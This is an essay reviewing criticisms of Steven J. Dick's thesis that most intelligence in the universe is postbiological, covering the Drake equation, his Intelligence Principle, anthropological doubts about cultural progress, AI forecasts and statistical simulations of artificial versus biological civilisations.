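# Criticisms of Steven J. Dick's postbiological universe thesis

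## Dick's argument and the weaknesses he admitted

The postbiological universe thesis is the claim that most intelligence in the universe, if there is any beyond Earth, is artificial and no longer biological. Steven J. Dick, an American astronomer and historian of science, argued for it in *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003), which reappeared in a 2009 NASA volume as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He worked at the US Naval Observatory when he wrote the paper and was NASA's chief historian from 2003 to 2009. A few writers had raised the idea before him, but he thought nobody had followed it through. The earliest he cites are Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, in 1966.

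Critics object that the thesis assumes culture has a direction, applies uncertain forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) to the whole universe, projects human ideas of intelligence onto aliens, and is untestable. Some respond to Dick by name, while others criticize broader ideas on which his argument depends.

### SETI and the Drake equation

Dick addressed his paper to people working on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which mostly means looking for radio or optical signals from other civilisations. The astronomer Frank Drake began the first modern radio search in 1960. His name is also on the equation that SETI researchers use to estimate how many civilisations there might be to detect:

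N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of technological civilisations in our galaxy. R is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of those stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each system. The next three factors are the fractions of such planets on which life, then intelligence, then technology arises. L is the lifetime of a technological civilisation. If the first six factors multiply to about one new civilisation a year, N is about equal to L in years, so estimates of N tend to depend on the value assumed for L.

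Dick argued that SETI researchers took the astronomy and biology in the Drake equation seriously but neglected the culture. They agreed that aliens would probably be far older than humanity, but pictured them as a more advanced version of humanity. He wanted researchers to consider how both biology and culture would change over billions of years, which he called Stapledonian time scales after the novelist Olaf Stapledon. Cultural evolution here means change in what a society knows, makes and does, passed on by learning rather than genes.

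### Three premises

Dick's argument starts with how old extraterrestrial intelligence could be. He estimated that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, when there were already enough heavy elements for rocky planets. If intelligence took another five billion years to evolve, as on Earth, the first minds appeared about 7.5 billion years ago (four to five billion in our own galaxy). Drawing also on other astronomers' estimates, he put the maximum age of extraterrestrial intelligence at 1.7 to 8 billion years. The low end comes from the astronomer Ray Norris, whose 1.7 billion years was a median, not a maximum, and the five billion years for intelligence is based on Earth alone. Dick noted that an error of a billion years would not undermine his argument, because the cultural changes he had in mind take only thousands of years.

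His second premise, that L exceeds 100 years and is probably much larger, has much less evidence behind it. Humanity is the only known case and has had radio for about a century, so any higher figure rests on argument. Dick pointed out that human civilisation has survived five thousand years in which particular civilisations fell, and he thought that even a nuclear war would leave some part of it able to carry on. He was more worried about natural disasters. An impact big enough to bring down civilisation might come every 300,000 years, and an extinction on the scale of the dinosaurs' every few tens of millions. If no civilisation can overcome such events, L is at most tens of millions of years. If some can, perhaps by moving into space, L could run to billions. He also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who gave civilisation a 70 percent chance of lasting five more centuries. Dick conceded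 that none of this has "the certainty of rigorous deduction".

The third premise is that in the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence. The claim about speed is hard to dispute, since by Dick's account the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while human societies have changed beyond recognition. But a fast process could lead anywhere, so Dick needed something more to support his claim about the outcome.

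### The Intelligence Principle

Dick first looked for an established theory of cultural evolution and did not find one. He described two broad families of models. In the Spencerian model, named after the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies advance through set stages from simple to complex, a view most social scientists have judged too simple. In Darwinian models, cultural traits vary, pass from person to person and undergo selection, with no built-in direction. He reviewed several Darwinian models, including sociobiology and memetics (the idea that units of culture copy themselves as genes do), and concluded that all had considerable problems and none had won wide acceptance. Even a good theory might not have helped him, since biologists have a good theory of natural selection and still cannot use it to predict what will evolve.

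Dick therefore relied on "the extrapolation of current trends", of which he considered several: genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology, space travel and AI. He ranked them using the Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving ...", and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Anyone who accepts this would rank AI first, and would see biotechnology as a step towards AI, nanotechnology as a way of building it and space travel as a way of spreading it. Genetic engineering might also raise intelligence, but only within the limits of the human brain.

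Dick introduced the principle as a rule for choosing among trends, just after saying that no theory was available for that purpose. He argued that better-informed groups gain an advantage over others and that greater intelligence let *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids, so a society that passed up the chance to become more intelligent would do so at its peril. These are reasons to think intelligence is useful, but they don't show that it outweighs everything else people want from their societies, such as security or wealth. On that point Dick mostly relied on assertion, writing that culture may have many driving forces but none so fundamental or so strong. In the summary of the same paper, he put it more weakly, as "a central driving force". If intelligence is only one such force among several, the case for putting AI above every other trend is much weaker.

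The principle is also not enough by itself, because it covers only improvements that are possible. Dick therefore needed to assume what he called strong AI, the position that it is possible to build machines functionally equal or superior to human intelligence.

### What the thesis predicts

The outcome then depends on L, which Dick counted from the start of the electronic computer age. On Earth, that nearly coincided with the start of radio communication.

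| Lifetime of a civilisation (L) | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilisations scarce but near our own level; a search for electromagnetic signals could succeed |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Human-machine hybrid | A mixture of search techniques |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct electromagnetic contact unlikely |

The boundaries are less exact than they look in a table. In the text, Dick put the changeover at a few hundred or a few thousand years, and he based that timing on forecasts about AI on Earth.

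Dick leaves unclear how long civilisations must typically last for his thesis to hold. His summary makes the thesis depend on civilisations typically lasting more than 1,000 years, but his definition sets a weaker condition, since it counts intelligence "in proportion to its longevity". Suppose that 99 of every 100 civilisations die after 500 years and one survives for a million. The typical civilisation never gets past the hybrid stage, yet the survivor accounts for about 95 percent of all the years that civilisations exist, and nearly all of its years are postbiological. Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto, made a similar point in response to Dick's presentation of the idea at a SETI symposium in April 2002. In *Post-biological Implications for SETI*, Tough (2002) observed that a postbiological galaxy could arise from just one or two long-lived civilisations that gradually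 spread. He called the thesis "quite likely, or at least quite possible", though he reached that verdict by extrapolating today's science, much as Dick had.

Dick's thesis is conditional. It holds that if intelligence exists beyond Earth, and if some of it lasts, then most of it is probably artificial. Dick said he made the same assumption as ordinary SETI about how often intelligence evolves. If humanity is alone, the only intelligence is biological and the thesis fails. The physicist Frank Tipler held that extraterrestrials do not exist, which for him also ruled out alien machines. Evidence that intelligent life is rare would therefore count against Dick's thesis, but it would count equally against ordinary SETI.

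### How sure he was

Dick's confidence varied, sometimes within a few paragraphs. In the 2003 paper he wrote that once L passes 1,000 years, the change to a postbiological universe has "almost certainly" happened. He called the thesis as a whole a real possibility, "perhaps amounting to probability", just after admitting that without a theory of cultural evolution, nobody can predict even our own species' cultural future in the near term. It is hard to see how someone who believes this can be almost certain about the next thousand years. His answer was that Darwinian mechanisms are likely to be at work in cultures everywhere. But by his own description those mechanisms have no particular direction, so his argument still depends on the Intelligence Principle.

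Three years later, Dick took the idea to the International Astronautical Congress. In the abstract of his paper, *The Postbiological Universe* (Dick, 2006), he wrote that extraterrestrials "may have long ago advanced" to artificial intelligence, and invited SETI scientists, social scientists and AI experts to consider the idea's strengths and weaknesses. He stated the idea most boldly in a *New Scientist* essay, *Don't expect ET to be like us* (Dick, 2008), where he wrote that it "seems inevitable" that we live in a postbiological universe. Two paragraphs later, he granted that he had not made the argument "with deductive rigour", added that the case for the existence of extraterrestrials lacks it too, and asked only that people study the possibility seriously.

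Dick's later statements are milder. In an interview with the Library of Congress, *Astrobiology Chair Steven Dick Discusses Research, Tenure at the Library* (2014), he said that "maybe" biological life is a passing phase. Speaking to the oral historian Jon Phillips in *Steven Dick* (2020), he described the move to artificial intelligence as something that might have happened and that people ought to think about. "Inevitable" looks like the outlier, so it would be unfair to judge the whole thesis by that word. The claim worth testing is the conditional one, qualified by "probably".

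### The objections he listed himself

Between the word "inevitable" and the remark about rigour, Dick listed the objections he thought his scenario faced. The scenario assumes that intelligence drives culture more than anything else does, that strong AI is possible, that culture progresses in the long term, and that postbiologicals do not themselves evolve culturally. He did not answer these objections there, but he gave some replies in the 2003 paper and the later interview.

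The entry about intelligence is the Intelligence Principle itself, now listed as an assumption, which seems right. Dick had acknowledged in 2003 that his position on strong AI was contentious. He reasoned that it would prove increasingly true as the field had more time to develop, and that older civilisations have already had that time. This is a fair reply to the objection that strong AI is very hard to engineer, but it doesn't answer the objection that strong AI is impossible in principle, since more time would not help.

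In 2020, Phillips asked Dick how the Intelligence Principle could be reconciled with the present breakdown of agreement about facts. Dick shared the dismay but replied that the principle works at a higher level, over thousands or even millions of years. On that timescale, a few bad decades don't refute the principle, but most of recorded history can't be used as evidence for or against it either.

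The last assumption on the list is a strange one for Dick to admit, because his 2003 paper contains the opposite view. There he wrote that nothing in the universe remains static, that postbiologicals would go on evolving culturally, and that AI might not be the end of the process. Perhaps he was anticipating how others would read him. Still, the worry has some substance, because his table stops at 1,000 years, while the civilisations he was describing may be billions of years old. Over that span, AI could turn out to be as brief a phase as he took biology to be. His definition allows for this possibility if "postbiological" means anything beyond flesh and blood, but the possibility is harder to reconcile with his narrower claim that the intelligence out there now is AI.

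Dick suggested that the chief weakness of the idea might be that it "is not bold enough", because it is perhaps too closely tied to the world view of people living at the "dawn of the computer age". This is an odd concession, since most doubters think he went too far, but it bears directly on his method. In 2003 he had accepted that the next thousand years would bring important concepts that nobody can yet imagine, but he still expected AI to be a predominating factor in the year 3001. He made an exception for a change in human thought comparable to the origins of Western science, which by most accounts fall within the last thousand years.

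## Does culture evolve towards greater intelligence?

Long-term progress is one of the assumptions Dick listed in 2008, and it enters his thesis through the Intelligence Principle. If cultural evolution had no direction, a culture millions of years older than ours would presumably be very different, but we would have no particular reason to expect it to be more intelligent, let alone artificial.

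### A direction without stages

Dick called the principle a hybrid of the Spencerian and Darwinian models. He dropped Spencer's fixed stages but kept a direction, towards greater intelligence. He took the mechanism, selection in favour of knowledge, from Darwin. He added that cultural evolution is "goal-oriented" because mind governs it.

Such a combination is possible in principle, since selection can produce a long trend if the same trait remains advantageous, and people do plan ahead. But the trend lasts only as long as conditions favour it, and people can plan for very different goals. They have used their intelligence to win wars, save souls and breed better roses. The best version of Dick's argument is that knowledge helps with nearly all such goals, so societies with very different values would all want more of it, though how much more remains uncertain.

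In the psychologist Susan Blackmore's version of memetics, a Darwinian model of culture, memes spread whether or not they benefit their carriers. Blackmore contributed to *Cosmos and Culture*, the 2009 volume that Dick edited with Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer. In the introduction, Dick and Lupisella (2009) summarised her warning that blind copying of memes could be destructive enough to cause extinction. If she is right, selection among ideas could make a society less capable.

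### Who competes with whom

Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. Knowledge meets all three conditions, since societies know different things, teach them to their children, and often prosper or fail accordingly. But Dick wrote that he meant the principle primarily at the level of the species, where he tied intelligence to the size and structure of the brain. Living human societies show almost no variation of that sort. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning writes in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) that all humans today have "the same essential genetic endowment of intellectual abilities".

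Dick's example of selection at this level is the success of *Homo sapiens* against other hominids. That was biological evolution, among species whose brains differed. He wrote that in cultural evolution "the same will hold true", but he didn't explain why.

Variation would return if some society enhanced its members' brains or built AI. Dick warned that failing to improve intelligence might end cultural evolution "in the presence of competing forces like AI". This is a nearly circular reason for a society to build AI, because the threat doesn't exist on a planet where nobody builds it.

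The argument works much better for a planet with many competing powers. If nine of ten states refuse to build AI and the tenth builds it, the nine may have to follow or submit, so Dick's claim that a society passes up greater intelligence "at its own peril" is plausible in that case. But his thesis concerns civilisations that may be billions of years old, and some of them could have united their planets long ago. A worldwide society that could enforce a ban on AI would have no rival at home. It might have one around another star, but assuming that such rivals are common means assuming much of what Dick set out to show.

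Natural disasters could partly replace competition from a rival, since a society that couldn't deflect a large asteroid might not survive the impact. Because Dick weights intelligence by longevity, the survivors would count for most of the total. This seems the best way to rescue the selection argument for a united planet, although he did not put it in these terms. But this kind of selection favours only enough knowledge to survive, whereas Dick's principle has no such limit. Once a society can deflect asteroids and live on several worlds, becoming more intelligent gives it little extra protection from them.

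### The same brains for 100,000 years

If brain capacity has not changed in 100,000 years, as Dick's own figures indicate, then a rise in intelligence, in the sense he primarily meant, cannot have taken people from stone tools to spacecraft.

The timing is a further problem for Dick's argument. He credits the brain with the "big bang of human culture", which he dates, following the archaeologist Steven Mithen, to between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. On those dates, people had already had the same brain capacity for at least 40,000 years when it began. That capacity may well have been necessary, but something else has to explain the timing. Denning suggests changes in climate and social life. In the last Ice Age some communities gathered in larger groups, which led them to defend territory, settle down, specialise and make more elaborate tools. Each of these changes then encouraged the others.

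Dick can reply that his principle covers intelligence only "to the extent" that it can be improved. For nearly all of those 100,000 years nobody knew how to improve a brain, so the lack of improvement doesn't refute him. But it leaves him with very little evidence that culture increases intelligence. There is plenty of evidence that people accumulate knowledge, and because the principle puts knowledge and intelligence together in one phrase, that evidence seems to support the claim about intelligence too.

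Dick could define intelligence more broadly, so that writing, schools and computers all count as improvements to it. The historical record would then fit his claim fairly well. But a civilisation could keep improving its intelligence in that sense for a very long time, through better libraries and institutions, while its members remained biological.

### Anthropologists on progress

Anthropologists have their own reasons to distrust talk of progress. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European and American scholars ranked societies from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, which served to justify the rule of those at the top over everyone else. Denning (2009) explains in *Social Evolution* that many anthropologists now prefer a multilinear model, in which societies adapt to local conditions and follow different paths. She observes that scientists writing about SETI tend to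 combine all human experience into a single story, which reinforces the old idea that all societies follow one path.

Her chapter appears in the same volume as the reprint of Dick's paper. She cites two of his other works and thanks him as an editor, but doesn't discuss the postbiological universe or the Intelligence Principle. Her criticism doesn't fully fit Dick, because he had given up fixed stages. But he still thought cultural evolution had a single destination, which a multilinear model gives no reason to expect.

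A more damaging point in Denning's survey is that a widespread trait isn't necessarily an advantage. Neutral traits can spread by chance, and harmful ones can spread along with useful ones. Her example is farming. Many archaeologists now see its beginnings as a collapse of sorts, an inefficient fallback for people who had used up the resources that were easy to get. Farming still spread across much of the world. So even if every civilisation in the galaxy ended up with AI, it wouldn't follow that they had all been striving for greater intelligence.

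Denning comes closest to contradicting Dick in her 2006 conference paper, although its main text never mentions him. She criticizes a wider belief among SETI writers that technology develops as soon as a species is intelligent enough. She argues that people don't always use as much technology as they can. Many human groups lived well by gathering and hunting with very simple tools, some until recently. Comparing all human cultures, Denning finds "no uniform endogenous trend towards greater technological complexity". If the urge to improve isn't universal among humans, it is hard to see why it would be among aliens.

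However, Denning also says that these groups kept their way of life until political circumstances forced them to change, which helps Dick because it is close to what he meant by peril. A society can reject new technology and do well for thousands of years, until it meets one that adopted it. Even if most societies have no drive towards progress, the world could still move in one direction if the few that grow powerful overrun the rest. Denning's evidence therefore counts against a universal drive, but much less against selection between societies in contact with each other.

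The same paper discusses a harsher critic, the historian George Basalla. In his 2006 book *Civilized Life in the Universe*, he wrote that SETI investigators go "beyond the limits of their knowledge and competence" on several subjects, including cultural evolution and the idea of progress. Denning quotes this with strong reservations. She thinks scientists and anthropologists reason about culture differently, and she points out that nobody is competent in extraterrestrial societies. The passage she quotes doesn't name Dick, and it would be an odd description of him, since he is also a historian and had read a good deal of the research on cultural evolution before deciding that none of the theories was adequate.

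### Evidence for a broad trend

Some researchers do find a pattern in how societies develop. One attempt, which Denning's survey describes in detail, is a 2004 study by the anthropologists Peter Peregrine, Carol Ember and Melvin Ember. They took a random sample of 20 archaeological cases and looked for eight traits. In ascending order, these were:

- trade with other societies
- food production
- social stratification or slavery
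- full-time government specialists
- full-time craft specialists
- a state of 10,000 people
- towns of more than 1,000 people
- writing

The traits formed a Guttman scale, in which a society with any one trait also has all those below it. A society with writing, for example, would have the other seven. Peregrine and his colleagues then compared this order with the actual sequence of events in eight regions, including the Nile valley and highland Peru. The order generally held, though several traits often appeared at about the same time. The researchers concluded that "there are universal patterns in cultural evolution".

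Denning questioned whether the pattern was strong only because the sample favoured early civilisations that had ended up alike, and asked how to account for societies that produced food without slavery or had large towns without writing. She also reported that this kind of scale works poorly for societies that lose a trait or replace it with another. These are good reasons to doubt that the pattern is "universal", but on a strictly local view of history, one would not expect the same order in several distant regions.

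Another case in her survey is closer to what Dick had in mind. The anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis studied how systems for writing numbers replaced one another in different societies. The histories varied a great deal, but the overall trend was from additive systems like Roman numerals towards systems like the Hindu-Arabic numerals used today. An intellectual tool thus changed in a consistent direction, even though societies did not go through the same stages. But this is a trend in what people know how to do, and it did not require them to become more intelligent.

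*The Contours of Cultural Evolution*, by Ortman, Blair and Peregrine, makes the strongest case for a general direction. They consider it undeniable that human societies have tended to grow in scale and complexity, especially over the past 12,000 years. They accept that local accidents explain much of what happened in any one society, but they compare this to a gas, in which each molecule's path depends on countless chance collisions while a simple law describes the gas as a whole. The comparison supports Dick's reply to Phillips in 2020 that his principle operates at a higher level than the events of a few decades.

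This evidence does not support Dick's claim that intelligence drives the trend. Ortman and colleagues do not list intelligence as a cause. They attribute the trend to economies of scale, the division of labour that large societies make possible, and a growing ability to capture and distribute energy, and add that people innovate by recombining things that already exist. A society of a million specialists can know and do far more than a village, even if nobody in it is cleverer than the villagers. Dick can therefore claim some good evidence that culture has had a direction on Earth, but the same evidence suggests that the direction is towards size and complexity. He still needs the Intelligence Principle to argue that this trend leads to artificial minds.

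### How much biology carries over

In 2016, the theologian Ted Peters used biology to argue against the idea of progress. He was criticising predictions of postbiological aliens by the physicist Paul Davies, the astronomer Martin Rees and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and did not name Dick. Peters drew on the evolutionary biologists Ernst Mayr and Francisco Ayala, who both denied that evolution is directed towards intelligence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagrees, arguing that unrelated species repeatedly evolve the same solutions, a process called convergence, and that intelligence is one of them.

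This dispute bears more on how many intelligent species there are than on what becomes of them. The trend Dick proposed begins only after intelligence has appeared. If Mayr was right, there may be very few civilisations, but those few could still become artificial. Conway Morris's view gives Dick's thesis little support, since a tendency for animals to evolve intelligence is not evidence that civilisations go on to increase it.

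Peters also conceded that purpose could steer evolution in the future, even if it never has before. That is much of what Dick meant by "goal-oriented", though it leaves open whether the purpose would be greater intelligence.

### When more intelligence stops paying

If intelligence increases because it is useful, it should stop increasing when the benefits no longer justify the resources it requires. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter makes a similar argument about social complexity. According to Denning's survey, he holds that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, but each new layer of complexity requires more resources and achieves less than the one before. Eventually a society does better to leave a problem unsolved. Tainter thinks collapse can then be a rational adaptation that benefits some members of the society.

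Tainter's reasoning about complexity also applies to intelligence if greater intelligence requires ever more resources. Selection might then halt its growth, or even reverse it. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, and a very old civilisation, safe from rivals and looked after by reliable machines, might similarly lose abilities it no longer needed. Nobody has seen this happen to a civilisation, so it is only a possible counterexample, but it follows from the same Darwinian reasoning that Dick used.

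Such a decline might be less likely among machines. Dick expected a postbiological parent to pass on everything it knew to the next generation, so that knowledge would accumulate without loss. This wouldn't give a machine civilisation a reason to learn more, however. Even if its intelligence did decline, its minds would still be artificial. Declining intelligence is therefore a bigger problem for the Intelligence Principle than for the thesis Dick built on it, unless the decline begins while a civilisation is still biological.

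### Other driving forces

Lupisella, Dick's co-editor, is the only critic here who addresses the Intelligence Principle by name. In *Cosmocultural Evolution*, he quotes both the principle and the warning about peril. He agrees that intelligence and technology have played a dominant role in improving human life, then asks, "But is that enough?" He proposes a "post-intelligent" universe in which, despite the name, intelligence remains, but morality and creativity also govern what societies do.

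Lupisella suggests this could happen because intelligence and technology make people more comfortable, so caring for others takes less sacrifice and people do more of it. Once everyone is reasonably well off, a society can turn to creative work and to increasing the diversity of the universe for its own sake. Lupisella admits that selfishness might prove hard or impossible to escape. He also mixes prediction with advice, writing that cultural evolution "will, and should" lead to such a universe. Only the prediction can count against Dick, and the evidence for it is thin. Lupisella points to existing moral and creative behaviour and to the growing range of beings that people care about. These examples show that moral and creative forces exist, but not that they will become dominant.

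His sequence also starts with growing intelligence and technology, so it looks more like a continuation of Dick's scenario than a rival to it. They disagree over whether intelligence directs cultural evolution. If moral and creative aims can determine how a society uses its intelligence, they can also determine whether that intelligence becomes artificial. A society that valued diversity as highly as Lupisella does might keep its biological minds alongside the artificial ones.

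Dick partly allowed for this when he wrote that how postbiologicals would use their knowledge and intelligence "presumably remains a value question no less than for humans". He was referring to machines that had already been built, but a society also faces a value question earlier, when it decides whether to build them.

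## Do forecasts about AI on Earth support a claim about the universe?

Even if intelligence drives culture, Dick still needed reasons to think that this process leads to machines fairly soon. He took them mainly from three authors' predictions about AI on Earth.

### The forecasts

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would match human complexity within a century and then surpass everything we know. Humanity's "artificial progeny" would take its place in what he called a "postbiological" world. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), also expected AI to take over, but without hostility, as people willingly had their brains scanned and lived on as software. Tipler, who denied that extraterrestrials exist, wrote in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that a machine as intelligent as a human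 should be possible "in about thirty-odd years". Dick noted that Tipler thought such machines would make people better off and did not necessarily expect them to take over.

In his article *After Life*, adapted from his book, Moravec (1989) explained how he arrived at his dates. He began with the retina, which sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries about ten results a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one result. The retina therefore does the work of about a billion instructions per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions per second. Computing costs had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a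 supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

The factor of 10,000 is not much better than a guess, but a tenfold error in either direction would move the dates by less than seven years. The software was far less certain. Moravec hoped to develop it by building robots that learned to see and move, roughly as animals had, and he expected "superb intellectual capabilities" to be on sale by 2030.

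Dick said he reached his conclusion by applying the Intelligence Principle and the insights of these three authors, among others, "to the entire universe". An obvious objection is that he turned the predictions of a few enthusiasts into a law for all civilisations. AI forecasters also have a mixed record. Jaime Green discusses Dick in *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, a Daily Beast extract from her 2023 book. She recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought a computer with human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), some independent estimates were much lower.

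Dick's argument needs three separate claims: that machines can match human intelligence, that they replace or absorb their makers, and that this happens almost everywhere. Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler all supported the first, but only Moravec and Kurzweil predicted replacement. Tipler pictured alien machines as still under the control of a biological species.

### Can machines match human intelligence?

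The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against strong AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which Dick cited but did not discuss. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

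If Searle was right, a longer rulebook wouldn't produce understanding. But he used "strong AI" to mean that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, whereas Dick meant a machine that is functionally equal to a human. The man in the room does answer the questions correctly. Searle also accepted that an artificial machine could think if it reproduced whatever in the brain causes thought. So his argument does little to weaken Dick's claim about function. It is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's uploads, who might talk exactly like the people they came from while understanding nothing.

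Doubts about engineering matter less, because Dick allowed older civilisations so much time. If human-level machines took 10,000 years to build instead of thirty, that would still be only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year-old civilisation's history. Missed deadlines like Minsky's therefore barely affect the thesis, except for Dick's estimate that the change takes about 1,000 years.

Recent progress has made the claim much easier to defend. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Williams reported that Alpöge found it working with Claude, the company's AI model (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets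 a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after running it through several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A human mathematician took part, but it is now hard to argue that the most difficult intellectual work is beyond machines.

AI models still make mistakes on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. This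 would probably not have surprised Moravec, who associated the hardest problems with machines that had to see and move.

Tipler's thirty-odd years end in the late 2020s, so his forecast looks far better now than it would have to a sceptic in 2003. Whether today's models already equal humans depends on how much reliability matters. Dick doesn't need to settle that, because he only needs such machines to be possible, and a civilisation with a million years to work on them could presumably make them reliable. Progress on Earth is also evidence that such machines are possible elsewhere, since the laws of physics are the same on other planets.

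### Do machines replace their makers?

Earth is a much poorer guide to what a society does with intelligent machines, because that depends on the society's choices and circumstances. MacGowan and Ordway, whom Dick quoted, wrote in 1966 that a biological society that builds highly intelligent machines must expect the machines to dominate it completely. The only safeguard they saw was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. This was also a prediction, made when AI research was rudimentary.

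The Riemann proof shows what AI can do, but it doesn't show that AI will replace people. The subtitle of Williams's article raises the possibility that the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and people who warn of an AI takeover may be right. They have much more capable systems to study than Moravec had. But their warnings are forecasts about one planet, and anyone who uses them to support Dick's thesis is extrapolating from Earth to the universe, as Dick did.

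Even a takeover might not lead to a postbiological universe. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a paper by Michael Garrett of the University of Manchester, who explored whether advanced AI could be a "great filter" that limits the lifetime of technological civilisations. Dick's thesis would hold if the machines destroyed their makers and carried on, but if both perished, AI would only have shortened the civilisation's lifetime.

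Dick considered whether people would refuse to let AI replace humanity. He thought Moravec and Kurzweil might have underestimated the "moral and ethical brakes" on technology, and remarked that the American controversy over abortion was minor compared with replacing the species. He cited the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick thought biotechnology was "relatively tame" next to AI, which suggests that resistance to AI could be stronger. He answered that such objections ignore cultural evolution and "may lose their impact over the longer term" as the Intelligence Principle takes effect.

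This answer is circular. A lasting ban on AI would be evidence against the Intelligence Principle, so Dick can't use the principle to argue that bans will fail. He could have made a better argument from time alone. A ban has to hold every year, because people need to get round it only once for it to fail. If a ban has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37 percent, and of lasting 100,000 years about 1 in 22,000.

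That calculation assumes the risk stays the same, though a society that had kept AI under control for 10,000 years might have become very good at it. It also treats the change as permanent, but Milan Cirkovic doubted in *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018) that the postbiological stage is final. He argued that in a broad range of scenarios it would eventually merge back into the living universe, until the products of culture were indistinguishable from nature.

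### One civilisation in a million

Green questioned both the narrowness of the AI future and its apparent inevitability. She pointed out that what Dick called cultural evolution was really technological evolution, although societies can also advance in the arts or in how well they care for their members. The astronomers she interviewed disagreed about how general the shift to AI would be. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute took it as given for humans and intelligent aliens alike, while Caleb Scharf of Columbia University called it one potential path. Neither could draw on a completed example, since machines have not replaced people even on Earth.

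Dick estimated that "only one in a million civilizations are biological". He assumed that a technological civilisation spends about 1,000 years in its biological stage and a billion years in its artificial one. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate, the number in each stage at any moment is proportional to how long that stage lasts, as in the Drake equation. The biological share is therefore 1,000 divided by a little over a billion, or about one in a million.

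The assumption that the artificial stage lasts a billion years is questionable, because Dick's evidence concerned how old a civilisation could be, which is weak evidence of how long one typically lasts. If the stage lasted only a million years, about one civilisation in 1,000 would be biological. That is still a small minority, so his conclusion could hold even if the billion-year figure is much too high.

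He also assumed that every civilisation makes the change, which sounds like a more serious weakness. The table gives the artificial share of 100 civilisations' combined years, if each has at least 1,000 biological years.

| What happens to the 100 civilisations | Artificial share of total time |
|---|---|
| All become artificial and last another billion years | 99.9999% |
| One becomes artificial for a billion years; 99 end after 1,000 years | 99.99% |
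| One becomes artificial for a billion years; one stays biological for a billion; 98 end after 1,000 years | About 50% |
| One becomes artificial for a billion years; ten stay biological for a billion; 89 end after 1,000 years | About 9% |

Reducing the number of civilisations that become postbiological from 100 to one hardly affects the result, but adding a single long-lived biological civilisation halves it. So the thesis depends much less on how common the change is than on whether any civilisations last a very long time while remaining biological.

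Dick's case for long lifetimes was largely about biological civilisations. If biological beings can survive for billions of years, he needs a further reason to think that nearly all of them become artificial before most of that time has passed.

One possible reason is that biology is fragile. Moravec noted that protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and is very sensitive to radiation, and Dick expected machines to tolerate extremes of all three much better. This is a good argument that machines would make better interstellar travellers, but a weaker one that a biological civilisation would die out on its own planet or in habitats it had built to suit itself.

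Olev Vinn questions the assumption that advanced intellect always leads to technological civilisation, and suggests that the most advanced minds in the universe might lack it. Dick's one-in-a-million figure covers only technological civilisations, so it leaves out any long-lived biological minds without technology. But he defined the postbiological universe in terms of the majority of intelligent life, so such minds ought to count.

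### A simulation using the Drake equation

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), Alex De Visscher, an engineer at Concordia University who does not cite Dick, compared biological and artificial intelligence statistically. He used two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilisations and one for artificial intelligences. Because most of the factors are very uncertain, he drew random values for them at least 100,000 times in each simulation.

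In his model, some species never build AIs, but AIs tend to last longer than biological civilisations. In the base case, he gave AIs a median lifetime of a million years, against 1,000 for biological civilisations. These effects roughly cancelled out, with a median result of 0.46 detectable biological civilisations and 0.68 detectable AIs in the Milky Way. Even so, he found that AIs were three times as likely as biological civilisations to dominate the galaxy.

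| Median lifetimes | AI dominates the Milky Way | Biology dominates | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological 1,000 years; AI 1 million | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Both 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Biological 1,000 years; AI 100 million | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

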